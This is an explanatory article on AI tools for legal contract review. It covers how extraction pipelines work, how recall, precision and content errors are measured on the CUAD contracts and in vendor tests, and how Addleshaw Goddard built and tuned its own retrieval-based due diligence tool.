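# AI contract review in legal practice: how tools are tested, how far lawyers trust them, and who answers for errors

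## What contract review tools do and how their errors are measured

Contract review means reading contracts to find, summarise or assess their terms. Lawyers may review a single agreement that a client is about to sign, or hundreds or thousands that a company has signed over many years. For these bulk reviews, law firms and company legal departments now give much of the first reading to software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

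The best-known use of bulk contract review is due diligence, the review of a company's contracts and other records before someone buys or finances it. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of LLMs on commercial contracts, gives the example of a technology company that wants to buy a video game company. The buyer's lawyers check the intellectual property agreements for who owns what, the shareholder agreements for liabilities, and the service contracts for anything that could disrupt the deal. A serious problem can lower the price or end the transaction. The review can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even when it finds no such problem.

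Among other terms, the lawyers look for change-of-control clauses, which set out what happens to a contract when one party's ownership changes. Such a clause may require the other party's consent, require only notice, or end the contract automatically. A buyer who overlooks one in a major supply agreement can lose the supplier by completing the purchase.

Companies also review contracts when no sale is under way, including lease portfolios and supplier agreements. Thomson Reuters' *Tabular analysis in CoCounsel Legal*, which describes one product for this work, lists among its uses tracking suppliers' obligations, finding renewal dates and identifying contracts that need amending after a change in regulation. Companies' lawyers also review contracts during negotiations. Many companies keep a playbook, a document that sets out their standard position on each clause and the fallbacks they will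 accept. Their lawyers compare incoming drafts with the playbook and mark proposed changes on the draft, which they call redlining.

Before these tools, lawyers left many contracts unread. In *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, Murdoch, head of legal AI at the British firm Mills & Reeve, writes that a firm working to a client's budget on a large transaction might have reviewed only 10% of the employment contracts or leases. Without a tool, even an imperfect one, the other 90% would have gone unreviewed.

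### Extraction, questions and judgement

The simplest task is clause extraction, in which the tool finds a given kind of term in a contract and returns its text or value, or reports that it is absent. Typical targets are the governing law and the expiry date. The answer is in the document, so a lawyer can confirm it by checking one passage.

Answering a question about a term is harder. Whether a change-of-control clause covers the sale of a parent company may depend on a definition thirty pages earlier and on an amendment in a separate file. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, and its *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* describes the range of questions its customers ask. Some require a value copied word for word, some a date or duration converted to a standard format, and some an analysis that draws on several scattered sections.

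Judging risk or proposing new wording is harder still, because part of the answer lies outside the contract. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that revises clauses in industrial contracts. The system had trouble with changes to budgets and milestone dates, and it did not consider which supplier was on the other side, although one supplier may accept wording that another rejects. Reading the text better would not reveal what a supplier will accept, and the system passed such revisions to legal experts. Playbook checks involve both the text and the deal. The tool in Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing based on the text, but deciding whether to accept a deviation requires judgement about the deal.

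Vendors draw the same distinction. Harvey's *What is AI Legal Document Review (and How Accurate is it)?* (2026) calls AI reliable for dates, party names, governing law and renewal terms, but recommends more human oversight for risk exposure and materiality (whether an issue is large enough to matter to the client). A vendor has little reason to understate its product, so this concession deserves some weight, though the page gives no error rates to support it.

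### From the file to the table

A current tool handles a contract in several steps, and each can introduce an error that the later ones cannot repair.

The first is text recognition. Many contracts arrive as scans, and software has to turn the image into text while keeping headings, tables and reading order intact. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, describe the system they built at Box, a document storage company. When they tested several conversion programs with the same language model, the number of fields the system extracted successfully varied by program. If files are named only with numbers, a tool may also have to extract dates, parties and titles first, so that lawyers can separate employment contracts from commercial ones.

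Next the software selects the text that the model will receive. Harvey's tool uses semantic search, which ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and gives the model a selection of them. If the clause is not in that selection, the model cannot fetch it. Han and Jalagam measured how much this step can affect results. One model scored 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 with an ideal ranking of passages, built from the correct answers, but 0.66 with an ordinary ranking and the same amount of text.

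Other designs skip the selection and give the model the whole contract. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a test by the legal software company Onit of its own model, took this approach. *tabular-review*, an open-source set of instructions for Anthropic's model Claude, does the same and assigns one AI agent to each document. Harvey has also tried a model that searches the contract repeatedly. In Harvey's experiment, that model matched the quality of the retrieval version with about half the input text.

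The model then produces an answer in a fixed format, such as a date, a sum of money or one option from a list. It also gives a source span, the passage of the contract that the tool cites in support, so that a lawyer can check the answer quickly. Harvey observes in a discussion of citations that much of the efficiency is lost if a lawyer has to read the whole document to validate an answer. Spans can also be wrong. The *tabular-review* instructions forbid the model to compose a quotation from a section heading and the boilerplate that usually follows it. They also require a later pass that reopens a sample of the contracts and compares the quotations with the text character by character. In Harvey's tests of its specialised model, 84% of the cited sentences supported the answer.

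The lawyer receives the results in a table with one row per contract and one column per question. In Harvey's version, each cell holds a short answer, the reasoning behind it, citations, and a mark that shows whether someone has verified or flagged it, according to its developer guide, *Review Tables*. Thomson Reuters' *Review documents with tabular analysis in CoCounsel Legal* describes a competing product with the same layout, and both products accept up to 10,000 files. Harvey's *Rebuilding the Review Algorithm to Increase Accuracy and Speed* mentions a table of 30 columns and 1,000 documents, or 30,000 cells. At one minute per cell, a lawyer would need 500 hours to check them all.

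The tools of the 2010s worked differently. *A Dataset and an Examination of Identifying Passages for Due Diligence* (Roegiest, Hudek and McNulty, 2018) describes the approach of Kira Systems, an early vendor. The company's data covered 50 topics in 4,412 documents, and a statistical model called a conditional random field learned from such examples to label each sentence of a new contract as relevant or not. This kind of classifier needs labelled examples for every type of clause, whereas an LLM can work from a question a lawyer has just typed. But the classifier only highlights sentences that are in the contract, so although it can pick the wrong sentence, it cannot misstate what the contract says. Because generative AI is designed to create new text, Murdoch still recommends specialised tools for strict data extraction. The newer products use LLMs for extraction anyway and rely on the source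 span to expose an invented answer.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a buyer's lawyers have 1,000 contracts, and 100 of them contain a change-of-control clause. The tool finds the clause in 95 of the 100. Testers count the other five as misses, because the tool reports the clause as absent when it is present. The tool also reports the clause in 27 contracts that do not contain it, and testers count these as false extractions.

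Recall is the share of the clauses really present that the tool finds, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of the clauses the tool reports that are really there. The tool reported 122 and 95 were real, so precision is 78%. Testers often combine the two in one figure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This tool's F1 is 0.86. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are right, is 97%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that always answered "absent" would score 90%.

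Prevalence is the share of contracts in a set that contain the clause, 10% in the example. Suppose instead that only 10 of the 1,000 contracts contained it, and that the tool still found 95% of those clauses and wrongly reported the clause in 3% of the contracts without it.

| | 100 contracts have the clause | 10 contracts have the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 95 | 9.5 on average |
| Missed | 5 | 0.5 on average |
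| False extractions | 27 of 900 | 29.7 of 990 on average |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 78% | 24% |

Three out of four of the tool's extractions are now false, although the tool is no worse. False extractions come from contracts without the clause, and there are now more of those contracts and only a tenth as many real clauses. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little to a buyer who does not know the prevalence in the vendor's test set. The rate of false extractions among contracts that lack the clause (3% here) varies less from one set to another. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) call this the false-acceptance rate and report it beside the false-rejection rate, the share of real clauses that the tool misses.

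Contract review often involves looking for rare clauses. Liu and colleagues took their test questions from CUAD, a public set of commercial contracts with expert labels, and 70% of those questions had no clause to find. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, ran an older trained classifier on contracts from the same set. Precision was 23.5% for clause types that were common in the training data but 1.5% for rare types, where the classifier returned 10,621 passages when there were only 199 real ones. Recall fell much less, from 84% to 78%. Tekin had set the classifier to catch as much as possible, which lowers precision, and warns that the rare types may also be harder. These figures don't indicate how well current tools perform, but they show that precision can fall sharply while recall changes little.

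Precision is also a poor measure of workload. Across all clause types, Tekin's classifier had a precision of 8%, but 20% of the passages it returned matched a real clause. The figures differ because the precision formula counted each real clause only once, even when several overlapping passages matched it. A lawyer estimating how much irrelevant text to read through needs the 20% figure, which means about four useless passages for every useful one.

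Recall and precision, as defined here, measure only whether the tool found the clause. A content error occurs when the tool finds the right clause but misstates what it says, for instance by reporting that notice is enough when the contract requires consent. If the tool in the example misstated 19 of the 95 clauses it found, recall would still be 95%, but the lawyers would have a correct account of only 76 of the 100 clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli score content errors separately, among the clauses the model correctly detected, so that a good detection rate does not obscure them.

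All these figures depend on the ground truth, the answers that testers score the output against. Lawyers usually supply it. At Onit, at least two lawyers labelled each contract and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Even careful lawyers can still differ. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, nine lawyers reviewed 50 contracts for five topics and agreed fairly well on where the relevant text was, but less on where it began and ended. Han and Jalagam found mistakes in CUAD's labels when they followed their model's step-by-step reasoning, so some of the errors counted against a tool are labelling mistakes.

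Testers then have to decide what counts as a match. Liu and colleagues accept an answer only if it covers the whole labelled passage, while Tekin's rule generally accepts one if at least half of the words found in either the answer or the label appear in both. An answer containing only half a clause can therefore pass under Tekin's rule but fail under Liu's. Liu and colleagues also measure how often a model reports no related clause when there is one, which is the rate closest to what lawyers would call a miss.

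Even a well-made combined score can mislead a buyer who worries mainly about one kind of error. In Onit's test, on 24 contracts with 508 labelled fields, its own model had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.87, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.69 and 0.90. F1 puts Onit's model ahead, 0.84 to 0.78, but GPT-5.4 missed about 10% of the fields and Onit's model about 13%. Some researchers prefer F2, which gives more weight to recall, but on these figures it would still put Onit's model slightly ahead, 0.86 to 0.85. Recall itself is more useful to a lawyer whose main fear is missing a clause. *Effectiveness of In-Context Learning for Due Diligence* describes due diligence as "an extremely high-recall task". With so few contracts and no confidence intervals, though, the three-point gap in recall could easily be chance.

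### What a supervisor can see

Lawyers can catch false extractions more easily than misses, although the two look alike in a formula. In the example, the tool reports 122 clauses. A lawyer who opens the source span behind each one will strike out the 27 false ones and can correct the content errors along the way, after looking at 12% of the contracts. The five misses are among the other 878 rows, where the tool reports nothing, so there is no passage to open and they look the same as the 873 correct rows. To find them, lawyers have to read either the unflagged contracts, which gives up the saving that justified the tool, or a validation sample, a subset that they check by hand to estimate the error rate on the whole.

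The tool's record makes this worse. The tool is right 78% of the time when it reports that the clause is present and 99.4% of the time when it reports that the clause is absent. A lawyer who learns from experience which reports to doubt will doubt reports of presence and relax about reports of absence, where all the remaining errors are.

Designers have tried to make empty cells more informative. Harvey's table shows a dash when the tool finds no change-of-control clause, and the reasoning beside it now explains where in the agreement the tool searched. A lawyer can use this to notice that the tool skipped an obvious section. The explanation is less useful if the model misread the right passage, or if the clause is in a schedule where few lawyers would think to look. The *tabular-review* instructions replace the blank with three labels: the clause is not present, the text is unclear, or a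 human must decide. The last two alert a lawyer to doubtful contracts. A confident but wrong "not present" still gives no warning, so the instructions count cells with that label as part of the work still to verify.

How much of that work a lawyer should do is a matter of trust calibration, which means matching one's reliance on a tool to its reliability on the task. Overreliance is accepting an error that a check would have caught, such as copying the 27 false extractions into a report without opening the spans. Underreliance is needlessly rechecking reliable output, such as rereading 1,000 contracts for their governing law after tests have shown that the tool almost never gets it wrong. The right amount of checking also depends on how important the clauses are. Reading 878 contracts to recover five clauses is a waste if the five concern office supplies, but worthwhile if one of them belongs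 to the target company's largest customer.

Since reliability varies by task, a lawyer can reasonably accept one column of a table and recheck the next, but the record of what someone has checked is not always that detailed. *tabular-review* pairs each column of data with an empty one, in which the reviewer marks the cells that a person has verified. Harvey's *Using Review Tables*, a help page from July 2026, describes a command that marks every selected row as verified at once. This saves time for a lawyer who has read all the rows, but a colleague who opens the table later cannot tell from the marks whether the lawyer read them.

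## The CUAD contracts: where extraction models go wrong

A lawyer needs error rates for each kind of clause to decide which columns of a review table to recheck. Most of the public evidence comes from one set of 510 commercial contracts, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, described in *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Trained law students marked 13,101 clauses of 41 types in these contracts, and experienced lawyers checked their work. The types range from governing law and expiry dates to change of control, liability caps and non-compete terms.

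The CUAD contracts come from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. Each student annotator trained for 70 to 100 hours and followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three more annotators verified every label. Hendrycks and colleagues valued this work at over $2 million. On average, the text relevant to any one clause type makes up only about 0.25% of a contract.

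"CUAD: An Expert-Annotated NLP Dataset for Legal Contract Review" (2021) reports results for ten language models, all small by today's standards, which were trained on four fifths of the contracts and tested on the other 102. The best one, DeBERTa-xlarge, had a precision of 44% when set to find 80% of the relevant clauses. When it was set to find 90%, its precision fell to 18%, or more than four irrelevant passages for every relevant one. BERT, a model from 2018, had a precision of 8% when set to find 80%.

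Researchers still use CUAD, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard used it to test its own due diligence tool, but the dataset's labels have known weaknesses. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, leaves out CUAD partly because the annotations seemed to need review. Some labels for party names were a bare company name, and others were a whole phrase. The text is also less varied than the number of labels suggests. *MExAS* (2026), a test of AI search that draws on CUAD, merges 2,057 clauses that have the same wording as another clause.

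### Four models on 510 contracts

In June 2026 Yadav and Gurugubelli published LegalHalluLens, an audit of four LLMs on all 510 contracts. Each model received a whole contract and a list of the 41 clause types, and had to return the text of each clause or mark it as absent. Three runs per model produced 249,252 answers. A fifth model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), then compared the answer for each correctly detected clause with the CUAD label and failed any answer that differed in an amount, a date, an exception, or a "must" or "may".

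| Model and release date | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Content errors among detected clauses | Clauses present that the model found and stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 35.7% |

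All four models were far better than older classifiers at reporting that a clause is absent. The classifier Tekin set for high recall returned text for 45% of the questions that had no answer. When asked about change of control, it returned text for 75 of the 76 test contracts that had no such clause.

Llama had the highest overall accuracy, 89%, because about two thirds of the questions have no clause to find and it rarely reported one that was not there. But it was the worst at finding a clause and stating it correctly, which is the task a lawyer cares about. It missed 53% of numeric clauses, such as liability caps, and found and correctly stated only 12%.

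Content errors are between 51% and 57% for every model, but there are large differences when the clauses are sorted by the kind of claim they make.

| Kind of claim | Number of clause types | Examples | Content errors, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 5 | Liability cap, minimum purchase | 67–74% |
| Obligation or entitlement | 27 | Change of control, non-compete, audit rights | 65–74% |
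| Factual | 3 | Parties, governing law | 36–47% |
| Temporal | 6 | Expiry date, renewal term | 29–35% |

Every model did best on temporal claims, and its worst category was 38 to 41 points behind. A lawyer who relied on the average would therefore underestimate the models' accuracy on dates and overestimate it on obligations. Error rates also varied widely within categories. Averaged over the four models, content errors ranged from 43% for termination for convenience (the right to end a contract without giving a reason) to 89% for duties that continue after termination, though both count as obligations. The rate for change-of-control clauses was 68%. A firm deciding what to recheck would do better to use the figures for individual clause types.

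The reason numeric clauses do so badly is less clear. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that models fall back on typical figures from their training, such as a $5 million liability cap. They base this on the fact that the errors persisted even though the prompt explained what counts as each numeric clause. But those explanations help a model recognise the clause, whereas a content error occurs after the model has recognised it. The judge also classified 62% to 71% of all content errors as scope errors, meaning that the answer covered more or less than the label did, and most of the rest as added or dropped conditions. Wrong figures can therefore explain only a small share of content errors. They may be more common among numeric clauses, but the published breakdown does not show those separately.

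### Omission and invention

Some content errors have a direction. A model may drop a condition that is in the contract, for instance by leaving "within 50 miles" out of a non-compete clause, or it may add a condition that the contract does not contain. Yadav and Gurugubelli combine the two in a Risk Direction Index (RDI):

RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) ÷ 100

Here p_extra is the percentage of a model's content errors that add a condition, and p_missing is the percentage that drop one. For GPT-5.2 they were 21.0% and 4.9%, a difference of +0.161. For Qwen3-32B they were 3.5% and 23.7%, a difference of −0.202. Both models had a content error rate of about 52%, but GPT-5.2 added conditions more often than it dropped them, while Qwen did the opposite. Llama was close to Qwen at −0.190, and Gemini 3 Flash was nearly balanced at −0.024.

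A lawyer who opens the source span can easily strike out an added condition or a false extraction, but a missing condition is harder to notice because the clause still reads as complete. Yadav and Gurugubelli therefore prefer a positive index where a missed obligation creates liability, and a negative index where false alarms would use up reviewers' time.

However, the RDI covers only a small part of a model's errors, because it ignores missed clauses and errors of scope, which are the majority. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses and Gemini 3 Flash only 4.5%, yet GPT-5.2 looks like the safer choice by its RDI. Since the RDI compares shares of errors, a model with few errors can also have the same RDI as a model with many.

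A more serious problem is that some of GPT-5.2's "inventions" may be real contract text. The judge had only the model's answer and the CUAD label, not the contract. The models were instructed to include exceptions, conditions and cross-references, so a model might have quoted a condition from the next sentence that the annotators had not marked. The judge would have counted it as an addition, but a lawyer who struck it out would make the summary worse.

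### A debate between agents

Yadav and Gurugubelli also tried to reduce the errors by having several AI agents argue over each extraction. A Skeptic asks questions suited to the type of claim. For an obligation, it asks whether the answer includes every carve-out (an exception to a clause's general rule), and for a number, it asks whether the exact figure appears in the contract. A Supporter defends the extraction using only verbatim quotations. If the Skeptic finds that the tool extracted the wrong clause, a Re-extractor tries once more. An Arbiter settles any disputes that remain after the debate. A Verifier then searches the contract independently, and a Judge decides. The Judge can add a clause only if the Verifier confirms it and the debaters agree, and cannot delete a clause that the Verifier has confirmed is in the contract.

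This pipeline was tested on 120 of the contracts with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a small open model from 2026. False extractions fell 45%, from 524 to 287, and the false-rejection rate fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%. Content errors barely changed, going from 642 to 641. The same model plays every role, so the Skeptic tends to misread a clause the same way the original extraction did. The Skeptic and the Supporter ended up agreeing in 99.94% of cases.

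The debate therefore saves lawyers some work on the errors they can already catch by opening a source span, but does almost nothing about misstated clauses. The experiment did not test a debate with general questions, so it is unclear how much the tailored ones contributed. The 120 contracts were among the 510 that had revealed the failures, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on new contracts. The pipeline came ahead of GPT-5.2 alone on a combined ranking, but GPT-5.2 came first when the ranking gave more weight to recall.

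### Onit's lower error rates

In May 2026, a month before this audit, Lincoln and colleagues at Onit published much better results for the same kind of work. Their test covered 24 public contracts with 508 labels in 26 fields. The F1 score over all labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 across six models: Onit's own Olava Extract (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (all February 2026), and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Scores varied widely by field.

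| Field | What counts as correct | F1, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Exact match | 0.97–0.99 |
| Governing law | Exact match | 0.92–0.98 |
| Termination for convenience | Right option from a list | 0.89–1.00 |
| Assignment | Overlap with the labelled passage | 0.79–0.96 |
| Limitations of liability | Overlap with the labelled passage | 0.68–0.93 |
| Effective date | Same date text, or overlap | 0.77–0.88 |
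| Date of signature | Same date text, or overlap | 0.62–0.74 |
| Total contract value | Same amount text, or overlap | 0.60–0.70 |
| Annual contract value | Same amount text, or overlap | 0.25–0.48 |

These results partly match the CUAD audit, where governing law and the parties were also easy, but the order of the harder fields is partly reversed. Temporal claims had the fewest content errors in the audit, but no model in Onit's test scored above 0.74 on the date of signature. Liability clauses were among the worst in the audit, but the top score for them in Onit's test was 0.93. The two studies used different models, and their scoring rules differed even more.

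### One clause under four scoring rules

Suppose that a contract contains this invented clause, and that the annotators have labelled all of it:

> The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the preceding twelve months, except for breaches of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property rights.

The tool returns everything up to "months" and drops the carve-out. A company that buys the supplier would then believe its exposure is capped at a year's fees, when a claim over leaked client data could be far larger.

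| Rule | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer overlaps the labelled passage | Lincoln and colleagues | Correct |
| At least half of all the different words appear in both answer and label | Hendrycks and colleagues | Correct (16 of 26 words, or 0.62) |
| The answer covers the whole label | Liu and colleagues | Same as a miss |
| The answer keeps every amount, condition and exception | Yadav and Gurugubelli | Content error, missing condition |

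The tool's answer is the same in all four rows. Onit's rule measures whether the tool found the right place in the contract, and the strict rubric measures whether a lawyer could rely on the answer without looking at the contract. Someone who opens the source span and reads to the end of the sentence will see the carve-out, so overlap is a reasonable measure for a tool that guides a reader to passages, but a poor one for a table of liability caps that goes straight into a due diligence report. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, apply similar logic to AI-drafted clauses, scoring each by its worst defect.

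The strict rubric can also be too harsh. If the tool returned the whole clause plus a genuine exception from the next paragraph, the answer would pass under the overlap and full-coverage rules but count as a content error under the strict rubric, because the label lacks that exception.

A study outside law shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that the same outputs on an open-ended extraction task had an F1 of 21 out of 100 under strict matching, 43 under medium and 71 under lenient.

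ContractEval, the August 2025 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tested 19 models on CUAD's 102 test contracts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (both April 2025) had the best F1 scores, at 0.64. The best open model, Qwen3 8B (April 2025), scored 0.54, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scored 0.52, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) scored 0.50. GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7% of the clauses present. Its F1 and F2 scores imply a recall of about 69%, so it failed on about 31% of the clauses, including that 7%. The other 24% or so must be clauses that it found but did not quote in full. Most of its failures would disappear under a rule that accepted partial quotations.

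The same rule may explain an odd result in ContractEval. When Qwen3 14B reasoned step by step before answering, it wrongly reported clauses as absent less often (12%, against 17% without reasoning) and its quotations were closer to the labels, but its F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.39. Liu and colleagues think the reasoning overcomplicated a simple task. The model may instead have quoted more briefly and so failed more often to cover the whole label.

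A low rate of misses can also mislead. Gemma 3 4B (March 2025) never wrongly answered "no related clause", which Liu and colleagues call impressive for its size, but its F1 was only 0.19. This suggests that it reported a clause almost every time, whether or not there was one.

Scoring rules explain only part of the gap between Onit's figures and the audit's. Onit chose its contracts from filings in which a preliminary pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so its models had few chances to report a clause that was not there, whereas most of CUAD's test questions have no answer. Onit's F1 also counts both missed clauses and reports of absent ones, while the audit's 51% to 57% applies only to clauses that the models had already found.

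### How much weight the figures can bear

All the content error rates in the audit depend on one AI judge, and Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that no legal expert validated its decisions. Such judges can err in either direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about legislation, an AI judge failed 15% of the answers that human raters accepted and passed 3% of those they rejected. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded more generously than the examining committee for a Polish legal post and overlooked many weaknesses in legal reasoning. The judge in the CUAD audit was told to be strict, so it probably failed too many answers rather than too few. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, identifies task-specific rubrics as the best way to make AI graders agree with human ones, but the audit used the same five criteria for all 41 clause types.

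An overly strict judge would also exaggerate the gap between obligations and dates. An expiry date has hardly anything to leave out, while an indemnity may have six qualifiers, and a model can fail for omitting any of them. The 40-point gap partly reflects clause length, and does not mean that models understand dates that much better than obligations. The ranking is still useful to a lawyer, because a short summary is most likely to mislead when the clause is long and has many qualifiers.

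The categories are also uneven. The factual results depend on three clause types and the numeric results on five, so Yadav and Gurugubelli base their main claim on comparing obligations with dates. The 249,252 answers are less evidence than they appear, since each model read the same 510 contracts three times and gave nearly the same answers each time. That probably makes the published confidence intervals too narrow, although the difference in RDI between GPT-5.2 and Qwen is too large for this to explain.

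Small numbers are a bigger problem for anyone who uses only CUAD's test contracts. Tekin found that nine of the 41 clause types are present in at least 30 of the 102 contracts and absent from at least 30. Even 30 cases give only a rough estimate. A tool that gets 27 of them right may have a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Liu and colleagues report scores near zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and notice periods for ending a renewal, which by Tekin's count appear in 13, 7 and 16 of the test contracts. The low scores are a reason to test a tool on such clauses, but they are not reliable estimates of how often it will fail.

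Onit's study has the better ground truth for its purpose, because lawyers labelled the contracts specifically for this test and Onit scored the answers by fixed rules. But Onit is a vendor and was testing its own product, on 24 contracts, with one run per model and no confidence intervals. Its model, Olava Extract, led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.02. Onit had also trained Olava Extract on 89,517 labels from the same kind of public filing, in the same answer format as the test, while the other models received instructions but no worked examples. Familiarity with the format is an advantage where the scoring requires an exact match. The study shows that a small specialised model can compete with much larger ones on this task, but it can't show which of the leading models is best.

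Both studies used public documents that the models may have seen in training. Onit kept its 24 contracts out of its own training data but could not control what other developers used, and CUAD's labels have been online since 2021. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes such leakage as widespread. Its effect can be large in legal tests. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on public law questions fell by 19.8 percentage points after rewording. Prior exposure would make the models look better than they are, so it cannot explain the high error rates in the CUAD audit, and results on a client's confidential contracts could be worse. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that EDGAR contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, so ordinary contracts may be easier.

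The exact rates are probably out of date, because lawyers now have access to stronger models than the ones tested. The newest models in the CUAD audit date from December 2025, and the newest in Onit's test date from spring 2026. The scoring rule, however, affects any model's results.

### From finding clauses to spotting risks

Lawyers also need to know what a clause means for their client, and *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, October 2026) tested AI models on this directly. The test, from Japan, used 93 clauses from government-backed model contracts for deals between start-ups and larger companies. Each AI model received a scenario and a clause proposed by the other side, and had to list the risks for the client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Its score was the share of points it covered on a checklist of three to six items, drawn from the official commentary on that clause.

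The open models, including several that Shin had adapted from Qwen3.8-27B (2026), covered between 17% and 27% of the risks on the checklists. Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) covered 47.5%, although it scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice section of Japan's 2026 bar examination.

One example involved a trademark licence. Under Japanese law, if the licensee misuses the mark, anyone can ask for the owner's registration to be cancelled, and the clause was there mainly to prevent this. Shin's own model produced a fluent review that raised missing royalties, an unclear term and weak quality control but overlooked the cancellation risk, which Claude identified. A lawyer who read only that model's review would have found sensible points and no sign that the main one was missing.

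Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checklists from the commentary and graded the answers, including its own, and Shin warns that it may have favoured itself. A model gets no credit for raising a real risk that the commentary does not mention, so a low score is not an error rate. Shin reports no score for lawyers on the same clauses, so it is unclear how much of each checklist a competent human reviewer would have covered.

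## Addleshaw Goddard: a law firm tests its own due diligence tool

The British law firm Addleshaw Goddard has used machine learning in due diligence since 2014. Its staff typically trained a model on some of a deal's documents, checked and scored the output, and then ran the model on the rest. Paralegals or junior lawyers reviewed the results, and a more senior lawyer used them to identify risks and advise the client. Raini, Kennedy and colleagues estimate in *The RAG Report* that this routine cut manual review by about 80% and total due diligence time by about half.

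The percentage stayed the same however large the job was, so 10,000 documents still took about a hundred times as much human review as 100. The models returned only a clause's text or a yes or no, and people had to turn that into an answer for the client. A model could also miss a clause or answer yes based on the wrong passage, so the firm kept checking the output.

By 2024 the firm wanted an LLM platform for company acquisitions that would sort a deal's documents, answer set questions about each one and draft the due diligence report. Its technologists began with clause extraction and tested it on the public CUAD contracts so they could share the results, which they published in October 2024. The study is more credible than a vendor's because the firm was not selling the tool. But the same team had chosen to build a tool rather than buy one, so it was testing its own decision.

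### How the tool searches a contract

The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document for relevant passages and a language model answers from those passages alone. Raini and colleagues preferred this to giving the model whole contracts, which cost more, took longer and in their experience produced worse answers.

The software first cuts each contract into chunks of 3,500 characters, roughly a page of text. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 700 characters, so a cut is less likely to split a clause. The team compared three chunk sizes on the 100 longest CUAD contracts, retrieving about the same amount of text each time. The search found 65% of the labelled clauses with chunks of 3,500 characters and about the same with 2,500. It found 59% with 4,500, presumably because a long chunk mixes the clause with too much other text.

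Two searches then rank the chunks. One is vector search, which compares chunks by meaning. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many tools compare the chunks with the user's question, but Addleshaw Goddard's tool compares them with a sample clause, because one change-of-control clause looks more like another than like a question about it. From a bank of hundreds of clauses, the team chose each sample for being the most similar to the rest. These samples have standard wording, so the search may do worse on clauses with unusual wording.

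Keyword search looks for typical pairs of words. If "change" and "control" occur within five words of each other, the chunk gets a large boost in the ranking. "Written notice" is common in change-of-control clauses, but a chunk gets no boost for containing it because it appears in many other clauses.

The model receives the ten highest-ranked chunks in the order they appear in the contract, along with a prompt for the clause type. The prompt defines the clause, instructs the model to quote every example word for word, and allows the answer "Not found". The team revised the definitions as it found errors. For example, the model had often returned the date of the agreement instead of the effective date, so the team explained the difference in the definition.

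A follow-up prompt says that the model missed something, regardless of its first answer. A neutral request to double-check had made no noticeable difference, because the model tended to repeat that answer.

### What the search finds and what it loses

Raini and colleagues first measured the search alone by counting how often the labelled clause was among the ten chunks. The software searched with a plain question before tuning, and with the sample clauses and keyword lists afterwards.

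| Clause type | All 510 contracts, before and after tuning | 167 longer contracts, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | 99.1% → 99.8% | 97.8% → 99.4% |
| Change of control | 87.8% → 96.1% | 82.1% → 94.2% |
| Non-compete | 71.9% → 93.1% | 59.6% → 89.4% |
| Licence grant | 63.3% → 97.3% | 48.9% → 95.7% |
| Exclusivity | 52.0% → 95.1% | 27.0% → 90.7% |
| Weighted average of 14 types | 81.3% → 97.3% | 73.2% → 95.4% |

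Searches for governing law clauses hardly needed tuning, because these clauses are worded much the same everywhere and resemble nothing else in a contract. Searches for exclusivity clauses needed the most tuning, because a plain question about exclusivity can retrieve passages on exclusive rights to terminate or to use premises, and these can push a promise not to deal with competitors out of the top ten results.

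The figures for all 510 contracts overstate how well both versions of the search select chunks, because ten chunks cover the whole of a short contract. The figures for longer contracts, of at least 20 chunks each, are a better measure.

A clause reaches the lawyer only if the search retrieves it and the model then extracts it:

share of clauses found = share retrieved × share of the retrieved clauses that the model extracts

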